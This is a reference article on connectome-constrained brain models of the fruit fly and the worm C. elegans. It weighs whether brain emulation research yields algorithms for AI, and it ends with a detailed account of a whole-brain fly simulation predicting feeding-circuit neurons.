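# Fly and worm brain models as evidence on whether brain emulation research feeds AI

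## What connectome-constrained models are and what would count as spillover

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have mapped the connectomes of a few small animals, most notably the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and used them to model the animals' brains. A connectome-constrained model is a simulated network with connections taken from a connectome. The modeller has to assume or fit anything the model needs that the map doesn't show.

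Much of this work ultimately aims at whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces how an entire particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one, even for the worm. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. No existing model has all of these, so the fly and worm models are partial emulations, which reproduce only some parts or aspects of how a brain works. A large language model is not even a partial emulation, however well it writes, because nothing in its design copies a brain's internal structure.

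### Neurons, synapses and the main maps

Neurons signal one another mostly at chemical synapses, where the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). In the fly, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites, and researchers mapping the brain count each pair of sites as a separate synapse. Two neurons may share a single synapse or more than a thousand. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, therefore define a connection from neuron A to neuron B as all the synapses from A to B. A neuron's in-degree is the number of neurons that feed it, and its out-degree is the number it feeds. For neurons that lie wholly inside the fly's brain, the median in-degree is 11 and the median out-degree is 13, though one visual neuron, CT1, feeds 6,399 others.

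To make a map, researchers image a brain in very thin layers with an electron microscope, and software traces each neuron through the stack. People then correct the tracing, which is the slow part. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that correcting their map, FlyWire, took about 33 person-years.

The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* dates the start of the field to the 1986 map of the worm's 302 neurons. FlyWire followed in October 2024 with the whole brain of an adult female fly, but it left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord, which holds the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Two newer maps include the cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) presented MaleCNS, a map of a male fly's central nervous system, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The journal version appeared in September 2026, when Januszewski and Jain (2026) called MaleCNS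 the largest brain map to date by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped a female fly's brain and nerve cord together in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, and named the map BANC.

| Map | Coverage | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Detected synapses with both partners identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Worm, nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 10,000 | – |
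| FlyWire | Female fly, brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | about 42% |
| MaleCNS | Male fly, brain and nerve cord | Preprint October 2025, journal September 2026 | about 166,700 | about 125 million | 40% |
| BANC | Female fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 156,000 of 160,000 expected | – | 18% |

The incompleteness shown in the last column mainly affects counts of weak connections. In FlyWire, the software detected around 130 million synapses, and more than half of them have at least one side on a fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. Most of these fragments are fine twigs, though, and Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that the map still captures nearly all connections of ten or more synapses.

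Comparisons between models also depend on what each modeller counted. Dorkenwald and colleagues treat two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections. The MaleCNS graph has 25.6 million, which average fewer than five synapses each. Much of the tenfold difference therefore comes from the threshold rather than the fly. Neuron counts vary because models use different releases of the data. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes an earlier FlyWire release with 127,978 neurons. Most of the neurons missing from that release are photoreceptors, and some models of the "whole" fly brain have about the same number of neurons as the release.

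Each fly map also comes from one animal. Where FlyWire overlaps with an older map of part of another fly's brain, the strong connections largely agree, so a model built on one fly should apply to some extent to flies in general. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, which a fly needs to learn about smells, vary a good deal between individuals, and some of their wiring is close to random.

### What a connectome leaves out

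Electron microscopy shows the anatomy of a dead brain but not how strongly each synapse acts. Modellers usually estimate the strength of a connection from its number of synapses, which is reasonable but sometimes inaccurate. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

The images also don't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits. For the fly, software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images, and modellers then treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. This assumes that each neuron releases only one of these transmitters, although some fly neurons release more than one. The transmitter predictions appear accurate in aggregate, but any single one may be wrong.

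The models also depend on the neurons' electrical properties, such as how quickly a cell loses charge and how much input it needs to fire. Many simulations treat each neuron as a single point, but some large fly neurons have compartments that work partly on their own. CT1, which has thousands of partners, might therefore be better modelled as many small units than as one.

Fly maps also lack electrical synapses, the junctions that pass current directly between cells, though the worm map includes them. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who has long warned about this gap, told The Transmitter that a model built from chemical synapses alone will miss many parallel pathways.

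Other chemical signals, such as hormones and neuromodulators, act outside synapses and can change how a whole circuit behaves without altering its connections. Bates and colleagues identified many of the fly's hormone-releasing cells and matched some of them to the substances they release. A modeller can use this to locate the source of a signal, but not to determine its effect on each downstream neuron.

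A connectome records a brain's connections at one moment, so it does not show how they change as the animal learns. Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, calls that change "what makes a brain a brain".

Neuroscientists have disagreed for years about how much a connectome can explain. In a 2012 debate at Columbia University, Sebastian Seung argued that one could reveal the brain's computations. J. Anthony Movshon replied that even a complete connectome would not explain how the brain turns electrical signals into behaviour. Simulations built since then have identified some circuits that experiments in living flies confirmed, which supports Seung. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that visual neurons with partly similar connections did not necessarily respond alike, which supports Movshon. Wiring carries information about function, but not enough to model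 the brain without further assumptions, and what a model shows depends on which assumptions the modeller chose.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

The cheapest choice is to assume the same values everywhere. The modeller uses one type of unit, commonly the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. Every unit gets the same leak and the same threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is then

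w(i,j) = s(j) × n(i,j) × w

where s(j) is +1 or −1 according to the predicted transmitter, n(i,j) is the number of synapses, and w is one constant for the entire brain. This is certainly wrong in detail. Its virtue is that it leaves the modeller very little to adjust, so if the simulation predicts something true about the fly, the wiring deserves most of the credit.

A second option is to fit the unknown values to recorded activity, adjusting them until the simulated neurons behave like the real ones. But recordings are scarce. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that the best worm recordings cover about half the neurons when the worm is held still and fewer than a third when it moves freely. For the fly, it gives a figure of about 1%. With so few neurons observed, many different sets of values could fit the same data, so a good fit does not prove that the modeller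 has found the fly's actual values.

The modeller can instead train the network on a task. The map fixes which neurons connect, the modeller picks something the circuit presumably does, such as detecting motion, and a machine-learning algorithm adjusts the unknown values until the network does it well. Srinivas Turaga's group at Janelia built models of the fly's visual system this way. The method works around the shortage of recordings, but it assumes that a network with the fly's wiring will learn to do the task the way the fly does. According to Benjamin Cowley, who models the same visual system, the closer a model stays to the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match behaviour or recorded responses.

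Training can also go well beyond the animal's own repertoire. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, trained networks with the MaleCNS wiring to do addition and to describe events in simple English. Their network updates itself by the rule

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α tanh(u(t) + W h(t))

Here h(t) lists the activity of every neuron at step t, u(t) is the input, and α sets how fast old activity fades. W holds the connection strengths and is zero wherever the fly has no connection. Training sets every other entry freely, without using the synapse counts or predicted signs, so the pattern of zeros is almost all the model takes from the fly.

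When a trained network with a fly's wiring performs well, it is hard to tell how much credit the wiring deserves. The training methods come from AI research, and the performance may owe more to them than to the wiring.

### What counts as spillover

People concerned with AI ask about these models because brains efficiently solve problems that engineers would like to solve. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* quotes Carlos Ribeiro, whose team worked on MaleCNS, as saying that the fly's architecture could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems. Schons compares this to drug discovery, saying that people could search brains for useful algorithms as they have searched nature for useful molecules. That is good news for anyone who wants more capable AI, but some who worry about AI see a danger, because partial emulations might yield these algorithms long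 before anyone could copy a whole brain. Both views rest on the claim that brain research produces spillover, meaning the use in AI of knowledge or methods from research aimed at copying or understanding brains. The fly and the worm are the natural first place to check this claim because they have both the maps and the running models.

Spillover in this sense is broad. It takes in more than a century of anatomy and electrical recording, and nobody needs a connectome to show that some of that reached AI. Whether *copying* brains adds anything is a narrower matter, and it calls for a stricter test. The one applied here is this reference's own and not an established standard. A case passes if:

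1. someone can state the principle without mentioning the animal;
2. the principle beats a matched baseline, that is, a system of the same size with the same training and the same care in tuning, but without the principle;
3. the discovery depended on a connectome or an emulation, and not on older knowledge;
4. people outside neuroscience adopted it.

This reference defines a usable principle as a computation that can be separated from the animal and that beats a fair baseline. Copying a fly's exact wiring may work, but it doesn't yet provide such a principle. Until someone can identify which feature of the wiring is responsible for the result, engineers have nothing they can shrink, enlarge or combine with other methods.

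The requirement about older knowledge is easy to overlook, and FlyWire illustrates it. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the pathways from the ocelli, three simple eyes on top of the fly's head, towards the neurons that control posture. They found that neurons along the way receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the other side. From this they predict that the fly rolls its head and body to orient the ocelli towards light. This control principle can be stated without reference to the fly, but they liken it to a Braitenberg vehicle, an imaginary robot with light sensors wired straight to its wheels. That thought experiment is decades older than the map, so the connectome showed where the fly may use an idea that roboticists already had.

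Adoption is the least reliable of the four. It takes time, and MaleCNS reached a journal only in September 2026. Companies also need not publish what they use. Losing to a matched baseline counts more against a principle than lack of adoption, which may only mean that the principle is new.

Two weaker kinds of influence, shared tools and loose inspiration, do not count as spillover. Brain mapping and AI use much of the same software and many of the same techniques, but connectomics has largely borrowed from AI. Januszewski and Jain describe how neural networks trained to recognise images are used to trace neurons. If an AI company took back an improved tracing network, it would gain a better image-processing method but learn nothing about how flies think. Someone who cares only about the pace of AI might reasonably count shared tools anyway, but they are not evidence that copying a brain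 yields algorithms. In loose inspiration, an engineer borrows a word or a general picture from biology and does the rest independently. The "neural networks" of machine learning are the obvious example, since they have very little in common with brain tissue.

### Rewired controls and reservoirs

Finding a matched baseline for a network that uses a fly's wiring is difficult. The usual control is a degree-preserving rewire, which shuffles the connections but keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. A purely random network with the same number of connections is inadequate because it lacks heavily connected neurons like CT1, and a few such hubs could by themselves account for a difference in performance.

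Suppose four neurons form two closed pairs, so that A and B connect to each other, and C and D connect to each other. Swapping the targets of A→B and C→D gives A→D and C→B. Every neuron still has exactly one input and one output, but the two pairs have become a single ring, A→D→C→B→A. A signal that used to travel between A and B now passes through all four neurons.

Cho and colleagues repeat this swap across the MaleCNS graph until they have made five successful swaps for every original connection, which leaves about 0.6% of the fly's connections in place. As in the small example, the swaps remove most two-way connections. Roughly 30% of connections in the fly are matched by one running the opposite way, against about 0.5% in the rewired versions. Routes from the senses to the output neurons also get shorter. So if the fly's wiring beats its rewires, something beyond the number of partners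 per neuron must matter, but the comparison does not show what. Identifying it would require further controls that, for example, keep the two-way connections and shuffle everything else.

Some studies use reservoir computing, which leaves the connections of a recurrent network (one whose connections form loops) untrained and trains only a readout from its activity. An input sets off activity that circulates through the network, and the readout learns to turn the resulting pattern into an answer, often by taking a weighted sum. Cho and colleagues do the reverse, training the connections and fixing the readout. A fly connectome can serve as the untrained network, or reservoir, but random networks often work well too. A high score from a fly reservoir is therefore little evidence that the fly's wiring helps unless a rewired version with the same readout and tuning scores lower.

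## Three readings of the evidence

People who follow this research read the fly and worm models in three ways. Some think partial emulations will give AI developers usable algorithms well before anyone can emulate a whole brain. Others expect wiring maps to lead mostly to knowledge about biology, some of which could make AI safer. Sceptics think the models have so far shown too little to support either expectation.

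The disagreement is older than the fly maps. GreaterWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists a May 2014 post about OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, and differential technological development, the idea that people should try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and others have suggested that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before emulation itself. Much of the argument since 2014 has taken place on forums and in funding proposals, which get less checking than journal articles.

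### Partial emulation will leak usable algorithms

People who hold this view think whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default, though they don't object to a finished emulation. They think a human brain running as a program would start out with human values, and that it could think faster than a biological person and improve itself. It might then protect humanity from an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) that did not share those values. But they argue that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems on the way would do harm, because it would speed up AI without producing a person who could help. They also think research that makes any progress is much more likely to stop in that range than to get past it. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

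Proponents of the argument think partial results will probably come before full emulation, through steady, messy progress. They consider this far more likely than a scanning technology that yields nothing until it yields everything. A modeller would have to reproduce many parts and processes of the brain, and some are much harder to study than others. Some cell types are rarer than others, and electrical signals last milliseconds, whereas changes in gene activity can alter a neuron's behaviour over hours or days. Researchers can also partly succeed at each of these, with a model that is accurate for a short time or for one type of cell. Proponents define "partial emulation" broadly enough to include a highly accurate long-term model of a single neuron, even though it could not speak, think or learn.

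The next premise is that these partial results will be powerful if the project has got far towards a human brain, since a human brain is powerful. AI developers will want powerful results and will be better placed than neuroscientists to exploit them. They wouldn't need a complete animal either. Someone could take an emulated mouse brain, enlarge the cortex many times over and train it like any other AI system, and the result could be dangerous even though the original mouse was harmless.

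Proponents see a precedent in AI safety research. They say that researchers who wanted to make AGI safe had to study how AGI might work, and that their publications made AI more capable without solving the safety problem. Even if this account is right, it is only a partial guide, because it describes AI researchers adopting ideas from other AI researchers, who already used the same code and vocabulary. Adopting an idea from neuroscience would take them more work.

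On this view, machine learning adds to the danger because modellers use it to fill in what they can't measure. Many algorithms perform well without resembling the brain's, so each gap filled this way tends to make the model more capable but only slightly more faithful. Proponents imagine an emulation that behaves like a particular person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts, because it learns by inhuman methods that work about as well as the human ones. They cite the fly vision models from Turaga's and Cowley's groups as examples of this approach. They don't fear these models themselves, but worry that the same method would work on larger pieces of larger brains, and that AI developers would learn from each success how to repeat it.

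This premise also creates a problem for the argument, because if training supplies most of the capability, an AI developer may not need the piece of brain at all. The worry is justified only if the biological part contributes something that training alone would not have produced, or would have produced much later. Only a comparison with a matched baseline can show whether it does.

Proponents of the view that emulation research feeds AI argue that even a careful emulation project would struggle to prevent this. They doubt that such a large project could keep everything secret for the many years it would need to complete a human emulation. Copying the brain without learning how any of it works is possible in principle, for instance with a scanner that recorded every atom, but they argue that in practice researchers would have to build and test partial models along the way. Anyone who knew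 how to copy a whole brain would also know how to copy a small piece of cortex.

A project could also reproduce only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slow molecular changes that let a brain learn. Proponents accept that this would be safer, but they think it would lose most of the benefit. The copy might behave correctly for a second or half a minute, but over ten minutes or ten days it would fail to form new memories and concepts. Proponents think such a "one-minute human" would be about as useful as a large language model, which already exists.

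Proponents have the impression that AI has taken little from the brain so far, but they don't think their case depends on this. They say brain emulation is hard and has not progressed very far, so AI developers have had little to take from it. They predict that if a project came close to a true human emulation, it would have released powerful components well before then. They also think ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon.

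That concession makes the argument hard to test on flies and worms. If an existing model yields nothing useful to AI, a proponent can answer that the model was too crude or the animal too simple. Both answers may be correct, but the argument then rests on an analogy with AI safety research and on reasoning about projects that don't yet exist. A clear success would be stronger evidence than a failure. If some feature of the fly's wiring made an artificial system better than a matched baseline, that would show that even a crude partial copy of a brain can yield something useful to AI.

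Some investors are betting that the brain has algorithms worth extracting. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the startup Flourish in 2025. It aims to build AI models that use much less power than large language models. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money, and Alphabet's venture arm, GV, also invested.

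One of Flourish's neuroscientists has described the plan as collecting data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The company intends to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes, the instruments used to make the fly maps, and to study cortical columns, repeated groups of neurons in the mammalian cortex. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that consumption by more than a factor of ten. SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, the company plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

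People who think emulation research is harmful treat Flourish as confirmation that companies would seize on better brain data. They also point to Astera Neuro, a group with a similar plan. The investment in Flourish supports their claim that there is demand for such data, but it is much weaker evidence that the data will yield anything useful for AI. Investors can back a company on a modest chance of a very large return, and Flourish had announced no algorithm derived from its microscope data when it raised the money. Its approach also differs from emulation, because it aims to understand one part of the brain well enough to build something else and doesn't need to copy a whole animal.

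### Wiring maps yield biology

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might inform AGI, agrees with much of this but still wants more connectomes. In his case for connectomics, dated April 2023 on GreaterWrong, he divides the brain into two kinds of systems. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, including generating innate drives such as hunger and, he thinks, the roots of human social feeling. The rest of his argument depends on this division, which is his own theory.

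Researchers would learn different things from a connectome of each of these regions. Byrnes says that mapping the connections of the cortex mainly measures what machine learning calls trained parameters. The developers of a language model write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Someone who stole the finished numbers could run the model, but would learn about the training program only indirectly. An adult's cortex likewise contains the results of a lifetime of learning, and a map would show it at a single moment. Language models are already very good at applying what people know. In his view, the procedure by which an animal works out something new is what would make AI more capable.

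He also thinks neuroscientists have already collected most of what a map could show about how the cortex learns. They have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, atlases of gene activity in its cells, and a connectome of one cubic millimetre of it. Because the cortex has a similar design throughout, a small research grant is enough to study one piece closely, and mapping the rest would add little.

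The hypothalamus and brainstem don't repeat in this way. Byrnes describes them as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. He estimates that the few laboratories specialising in this work carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, characterising all of them would take centuries. A connectome would show what each group connects to, and so which groups to run the slow experiments on first.

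Byrnes wants researchers to work out those circuits before the cortex, so that they know something about what drives a safe system should have. If they work out the cortex first, he argues, they will have algorithms capable of AGI and no idea how to give them anything like compassion. He adds that the reward function, which scores how well things are going, is almost entirely unnecessary for building AGI, so commercial pressure won't produce a good one and someone has to set out to find it. At present, he says, nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the regions that work with it.

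In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a similar idea and ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains: those of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps might reveal what wiring mammalian reward circuits have in common and explain the differences in behaviour.

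Developers now shape language models partly with human ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that this trains outward behaviour and seems to leave a model's internal drives unchanged. They say mammals have several overlapping and sometimes competing reward signals that keep impulses in check, and no one has mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammal. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex mapped so far is about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and contains none of the deep structures involved in reward.

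Their plan depends on costs falling. A mouse connectome once looked like a billion-dollar project, but they believe newer methods could bring it to about $30 million. These methods swell the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve fine detail, and label neurons with protein barcodes so that software can tell them apart. They plan to complete a male mouse connectome by the end of the second year and have alignment researchers search the data for circuits that steer behaviour in the fourth. Both have a professional interest in the outcome. One co-founded the organisation that pioneered the type of research body they propose, and the other runs a group that develops the mapping technology.

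Some of the benefits they list are hard to reconcile with the claim that maps mainly help safety. They say the data could provide a wiring template for energy-efficient chips, and they expect the programme to train students in brain-inspired AI engineering. If they are right, a connectome would make AI more capable as well as safer. The chip template is also close to what Flourish wants.

Another difficulty is that the hypothalamus relies heavily on hormones and neuromodulators, whose effects a connectome doesn't show. Byrnes accepts that a connectome alone would not be enough. He would like to combine it with data on which signalling molecules each cell releases and detects, and he expects researchers to need much interpretation and many follow-up experiments. He also has serious doubts about whether animal data would carry over to humans, since human social drives may differ in important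 ways even from those of chimpanzees.

Byrnes and the people who think the research is harmful disagree about connectomics, but their views on emulation itself are much closer. He thinks that researchers who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already understand it well enough to build a brain-like AGI, and that someone would probably do so first. The AGI might come years earlier, because its builders could use artificial parts wherever their understanding ran out, while an emulation would have to reproduce the brain's own parts. This is nearly the same as the point about filling gaps with machine learning. When he hears of a plan for emulation research without any details, he guesses that the work will do harm.

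Byrnes also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. He compares the attempt to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time that way. Efficient simulation requires knowing which details matter, and anyone who knows that understands much of the algorithm.

Byrnes and his critics still disagree about whether anyone can separate the safe part of the research from the dangerous part. Byrnes wants to judge each project by what it would teach. His critics reply that many people have promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little acceleration, that the results have been bad, and that funders have not been able to tell in advance which projects would be worth it. They worry that publishing a mouse connectome would make it easier to build a mouse emulation, which someone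 else could then enlarge and train. Byrnes thinks the connectome would contribute little to that, because it would not show how the cortex learns, which he considers the important part of a mouse's intelligence. His critics are more confident about emulation in general, but say they don't know whether a project limited to connectomics would add to AI capabilities.

Byrnes's distinction suggests that a fly map should be a good guide to particular circuits, such as the ones that clean the antennae or steer the body, but a poor guide to learning in general, because much of a fly's behaviour is innate and its wiring is largely a product of evolution. Those circuits could still be useful to engineers. Evolution has in effect already trained them, so an engineer could use a network for detecting motion or following a smell without knowing how it arose. Byrnes's argument is about the route to AGI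 and doesn't rule out this narrower kind of borrowing.

### The models show too little to support either

Sceptics start from the point that a model can look like an animal without working like one. Eon Systems, a startup that aims to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit in search of pieces of banana. Within two weeks, claims that scientists had uploaded a fly had spread widely on social media. Zeleznikow-Johnston rejected these claims in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

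A simulated animal can move convincingly for reasons that have little to do with its brain. The shape of the body, the physics engine and any separately trained leg controller all contribute. If a modeller trained a network with a worm's wiring to control a simulated fly's body, and the fly walked well, nobody would conclude that worms have neural circuits for six-legged walking. The same doubt applies when the wiring and the body come from the same species, but it is easier to overlook because the result is what people hoped to see.

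A close fit to recorded activity doesn't remove the doubt either, because recordings cover so few of the fly's neurons. To show that it had captured the biology, a model would have to predict results that weren't used to build it. Preferably, these would be the effects of interventions, such as which behaviour disappears when an experimenter silences a given neuron, or how the animal responds when that neuron fires at the wrong moment.

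Scientists also have not agreed on what a "good enough" emulation would be, according to a contributor named Brown in an article from MIT's McGovern Institute. Davy Deng, a doctoral student there who wants to build digital brains of small animals, calls the nervous system of a small worm the most promising place to start.

The worm gives sceptics some of their best evidence. Forty years after researchers mapped its wiring, no one has emulated it. GreaterWrong lists posts titled *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, from 2014, and *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, from 2021. A connectome of 302 neurons was evidently not enough, and a sceptic would ask why the fly's connectome of 139,255 neurons should be. But the record is better than those titles suggest. Worm recordings have improved, and in January 2026 a contributor to the same forum argued that emulation had made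 notable progress.

If the sceptics are right, the present models are weak evidence for both of the other readings. A model that has not captured how a fly's brain works cannot supply AI with a fly algorithm, so any success at an artificial task would come from the training. Such a model also would not show that a map reveals how a circuit functions, and Byrnes needs maps of the hypothalamus to reveal this.

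Low fidelity matters more to someone studying how real drives work than to an AI developer. The researcher needs a faithful model, because a false account of compassion would be useless or harmful. A developer would use even an inaccurate copy of a fly circuit if it made a better robot controller than a matched baseline. Low fidelity alone therefore can't rule out spillover, though it does mean that one can't infer spillover from how lifelike a simulation looks.

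Sceptics also have to account for the fly circuits that simulations identified and experiments then confirmed. These predictions about which neurons matter for a behaviour are harder to dismiss than a video of a walking fly. A sceptic can reasonably accept them and still point out that identifying the neurons in a feeding or grooming circuit falls well short of reproducing how the brain works.

Another doubt is whether brain models will matter to AI, however good they get. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post from April 2026, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, even when distilled into cheaper models trained to imitate them. It also finds the safety case for emulation weak, because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI, and people and language models are cheaper sources of information about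 human values. A rough calculation in the post estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe at a rate of 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points) per billion dollars.

Most of that small value comes from a scenario in which governments have halted AI development worldwide and emulation has time to mature. People who think emulation research is harmful worry about the same scenario. They argue that a new algorithm from neuroscience could do the most damage during a halt, because authorities can monitor large data centres far more easily than they can monitor ideas. The two sides could therefore agree that partial emulations hardly matter while AI is advancing quickly by other means, but still disagree completely about what to do during a halt.

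### Four points on which the readings part

One disagreement is over whether wiring predicts function. If a connectome and a few crude assumptions are enough to predict what neurons do, researchers will learn a lot of biology from maps, and the sceptics will have to concede some of their case. If the predictions fail outside a handful of well-studied circuits, the sceptics will look right and Byrnes's hopes for the hypothalamus will look too optimistic. The answer matters less to the people worried about leaks, because they expect developers to use machine learning wherever the wiring is not enough.

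Whether wiring helps with artificial tasks matters more to them. If the real wiring consistently outperformed rewired controls, that would be the most direct evidence of spillover that a fly or a worm could provide. Byrnes could accept such a result for innate circuits and still deny that a map would reveal how a cortex learns. If the real wiring and the controls performed equally well, that would favour the sceptics, but only for the tasks and training methods tested.

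AI researchers have taken some ideas from nervous systems, including those of flies and worms, and this history can be interpreted in more than one way. If the ideas came from ordinary anatomy and electrical recordings, then brains can influence AI without anyone trying to copy them, and a ban on emulation research would not stop that influence. If an idea became available only because someone had a complete map or a running simulation, the case against emulation research would be stronger. People who make that case don't rest it on this history, but anyone who asks whether copying brains adds a danger of its own has to look at what the copying contributed.

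The argument that emulation research is harmful concerns human intelligence, so it also matters how much we can learn about large nervous systems from small ones. Neither the fly nor the worm has a cortex, where Flourish is looking for its algorithm, or a mammalian hypothalamus, where Byrnes, Marblestone and Payne hope to find the circuits behind social behaviour. Someone who believes that brains of all sizes share a few basic computations will take the fly results seriously as a forecast, while someone who thinks the important algorithms appear only in larger brains will learn from them mainly how well the methods work, and will wait for results from mice.

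## Whole-brain fly simulations and the behaviour they predict

Experimenters can switch single types of neuron on or off in a living fly, so they can check directly whether a map of its wiring predicts what the neurons do. The best-known check of this kind is *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire without training the network and compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on flies. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* described an earlier whole-brain model, which had only 20,089 neurons and had to rely on images of the cells to estimate which ones were connected.

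### How the model works

Shiu and colleagues took the neurons and synapse counts from FlyWire and classed each neuron as inhibitory or excitatory. They made a neuron inhibitory if software predicted GABA or glutamate at more than half of its output sites. They made all the others excitatory, including those that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. Each synapse has a weight of 0.275 millivolts, and every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations.

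The modellers took every constant except the 0.275 mV from earlier recordings and models of flies. They chose that value so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron of the proboscis (the fly's extendable mouthpart) fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's ability to pass a sugar signal to that motor neuron is therefore partly built in, but which neurons carry the signal and how other tastes affect it are not.

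Two equations govern each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting voltage of −52 mV, and g is the input still acting on it. The voltage drifts towards v_rest + g, while g fades within a few milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, the strength of its connection is added to g after a delay of 1.8 ms. If v passes −45 mV, the neuron fires. Then v returns to −52 mV, g returns to zero, and the neuron can't respond to input for 2.2 ms.

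If an excitatory neuron A makes 100 synapses onto a neuron B, each spike from A adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to B's g. The table shows B in steps of 1 ms, which is coarser than a real simulation but close enough to show what happens. At each step, v changes by (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and g loses a fifth of its value.

| Time (ms) | g (mV) | v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | A's first spike takes effect |
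| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 | |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 | |
| 5 | 9.0 + 27.5 = 36.5 | −47.9 | A's second spike takes effect |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 | |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 | |
| 8 | reset to 0 | −44.3, then reset to −52 | B passes −45 mV and fires |

Without the second spike, B's voltage would have peaked at about −47.5 mV, below the threshold. A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only through a connection of roughly 160 synapses or more, so most neurons in the model need several inputs close together in time. If an inhibitory neuron with 60 synapses onto B fires at the same moment as A's second spike, it lowers g by 16.5 mV, and B peaks about 1 mV short of the threshold and doesn't fire.

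A neuron in this network fires only if the experimenter stimulates it or another active neuron excites it, whereas real neurons often fire without any particular stimulus. This difference matters most for inhibition, because an inhibitory neuron can't reduce the activity of a cell that isn't firing.

### Feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. Taste neurons on the legs and mouthparts detect the sugar, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. FlyWire lacks the nerve cord but contains both ends of this path, so Shiu and colleagues could simulate all of it.

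They drove the sugar neurons at rates from 10 to 200 spikes a second. Only 45 neurons in the whole brain responded at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest, and MN9 was among those that became more active as the rate rose. They then drove each of the 200 most active neurons alone to see whether it was enough to make MN9 fire. They also silenced each one while the sugar neurons were active, and counted it as necessary if MN9's firing fell by at least 20%. In the model, 47 neurons were sufficient, and 14 of those were also necessary.

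Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could drive MN9. The fly needs five of the ten to respond normally, and the model identified three of those five.

The two neuron types that failed to drive MN9 show how the model's simplifications limit its predictions. One, Phantom, is probably inhibitory. It connects strongly to another inhibitory neuron, which connects to a neuron that excites MN9. In a living fly, Phantom may release that last neuron from inhibition, but the model has no ongoing inhibition, so activating Phantom has no effect on MN9. The other, Usnea, seems to depend on a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had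 been silenced.

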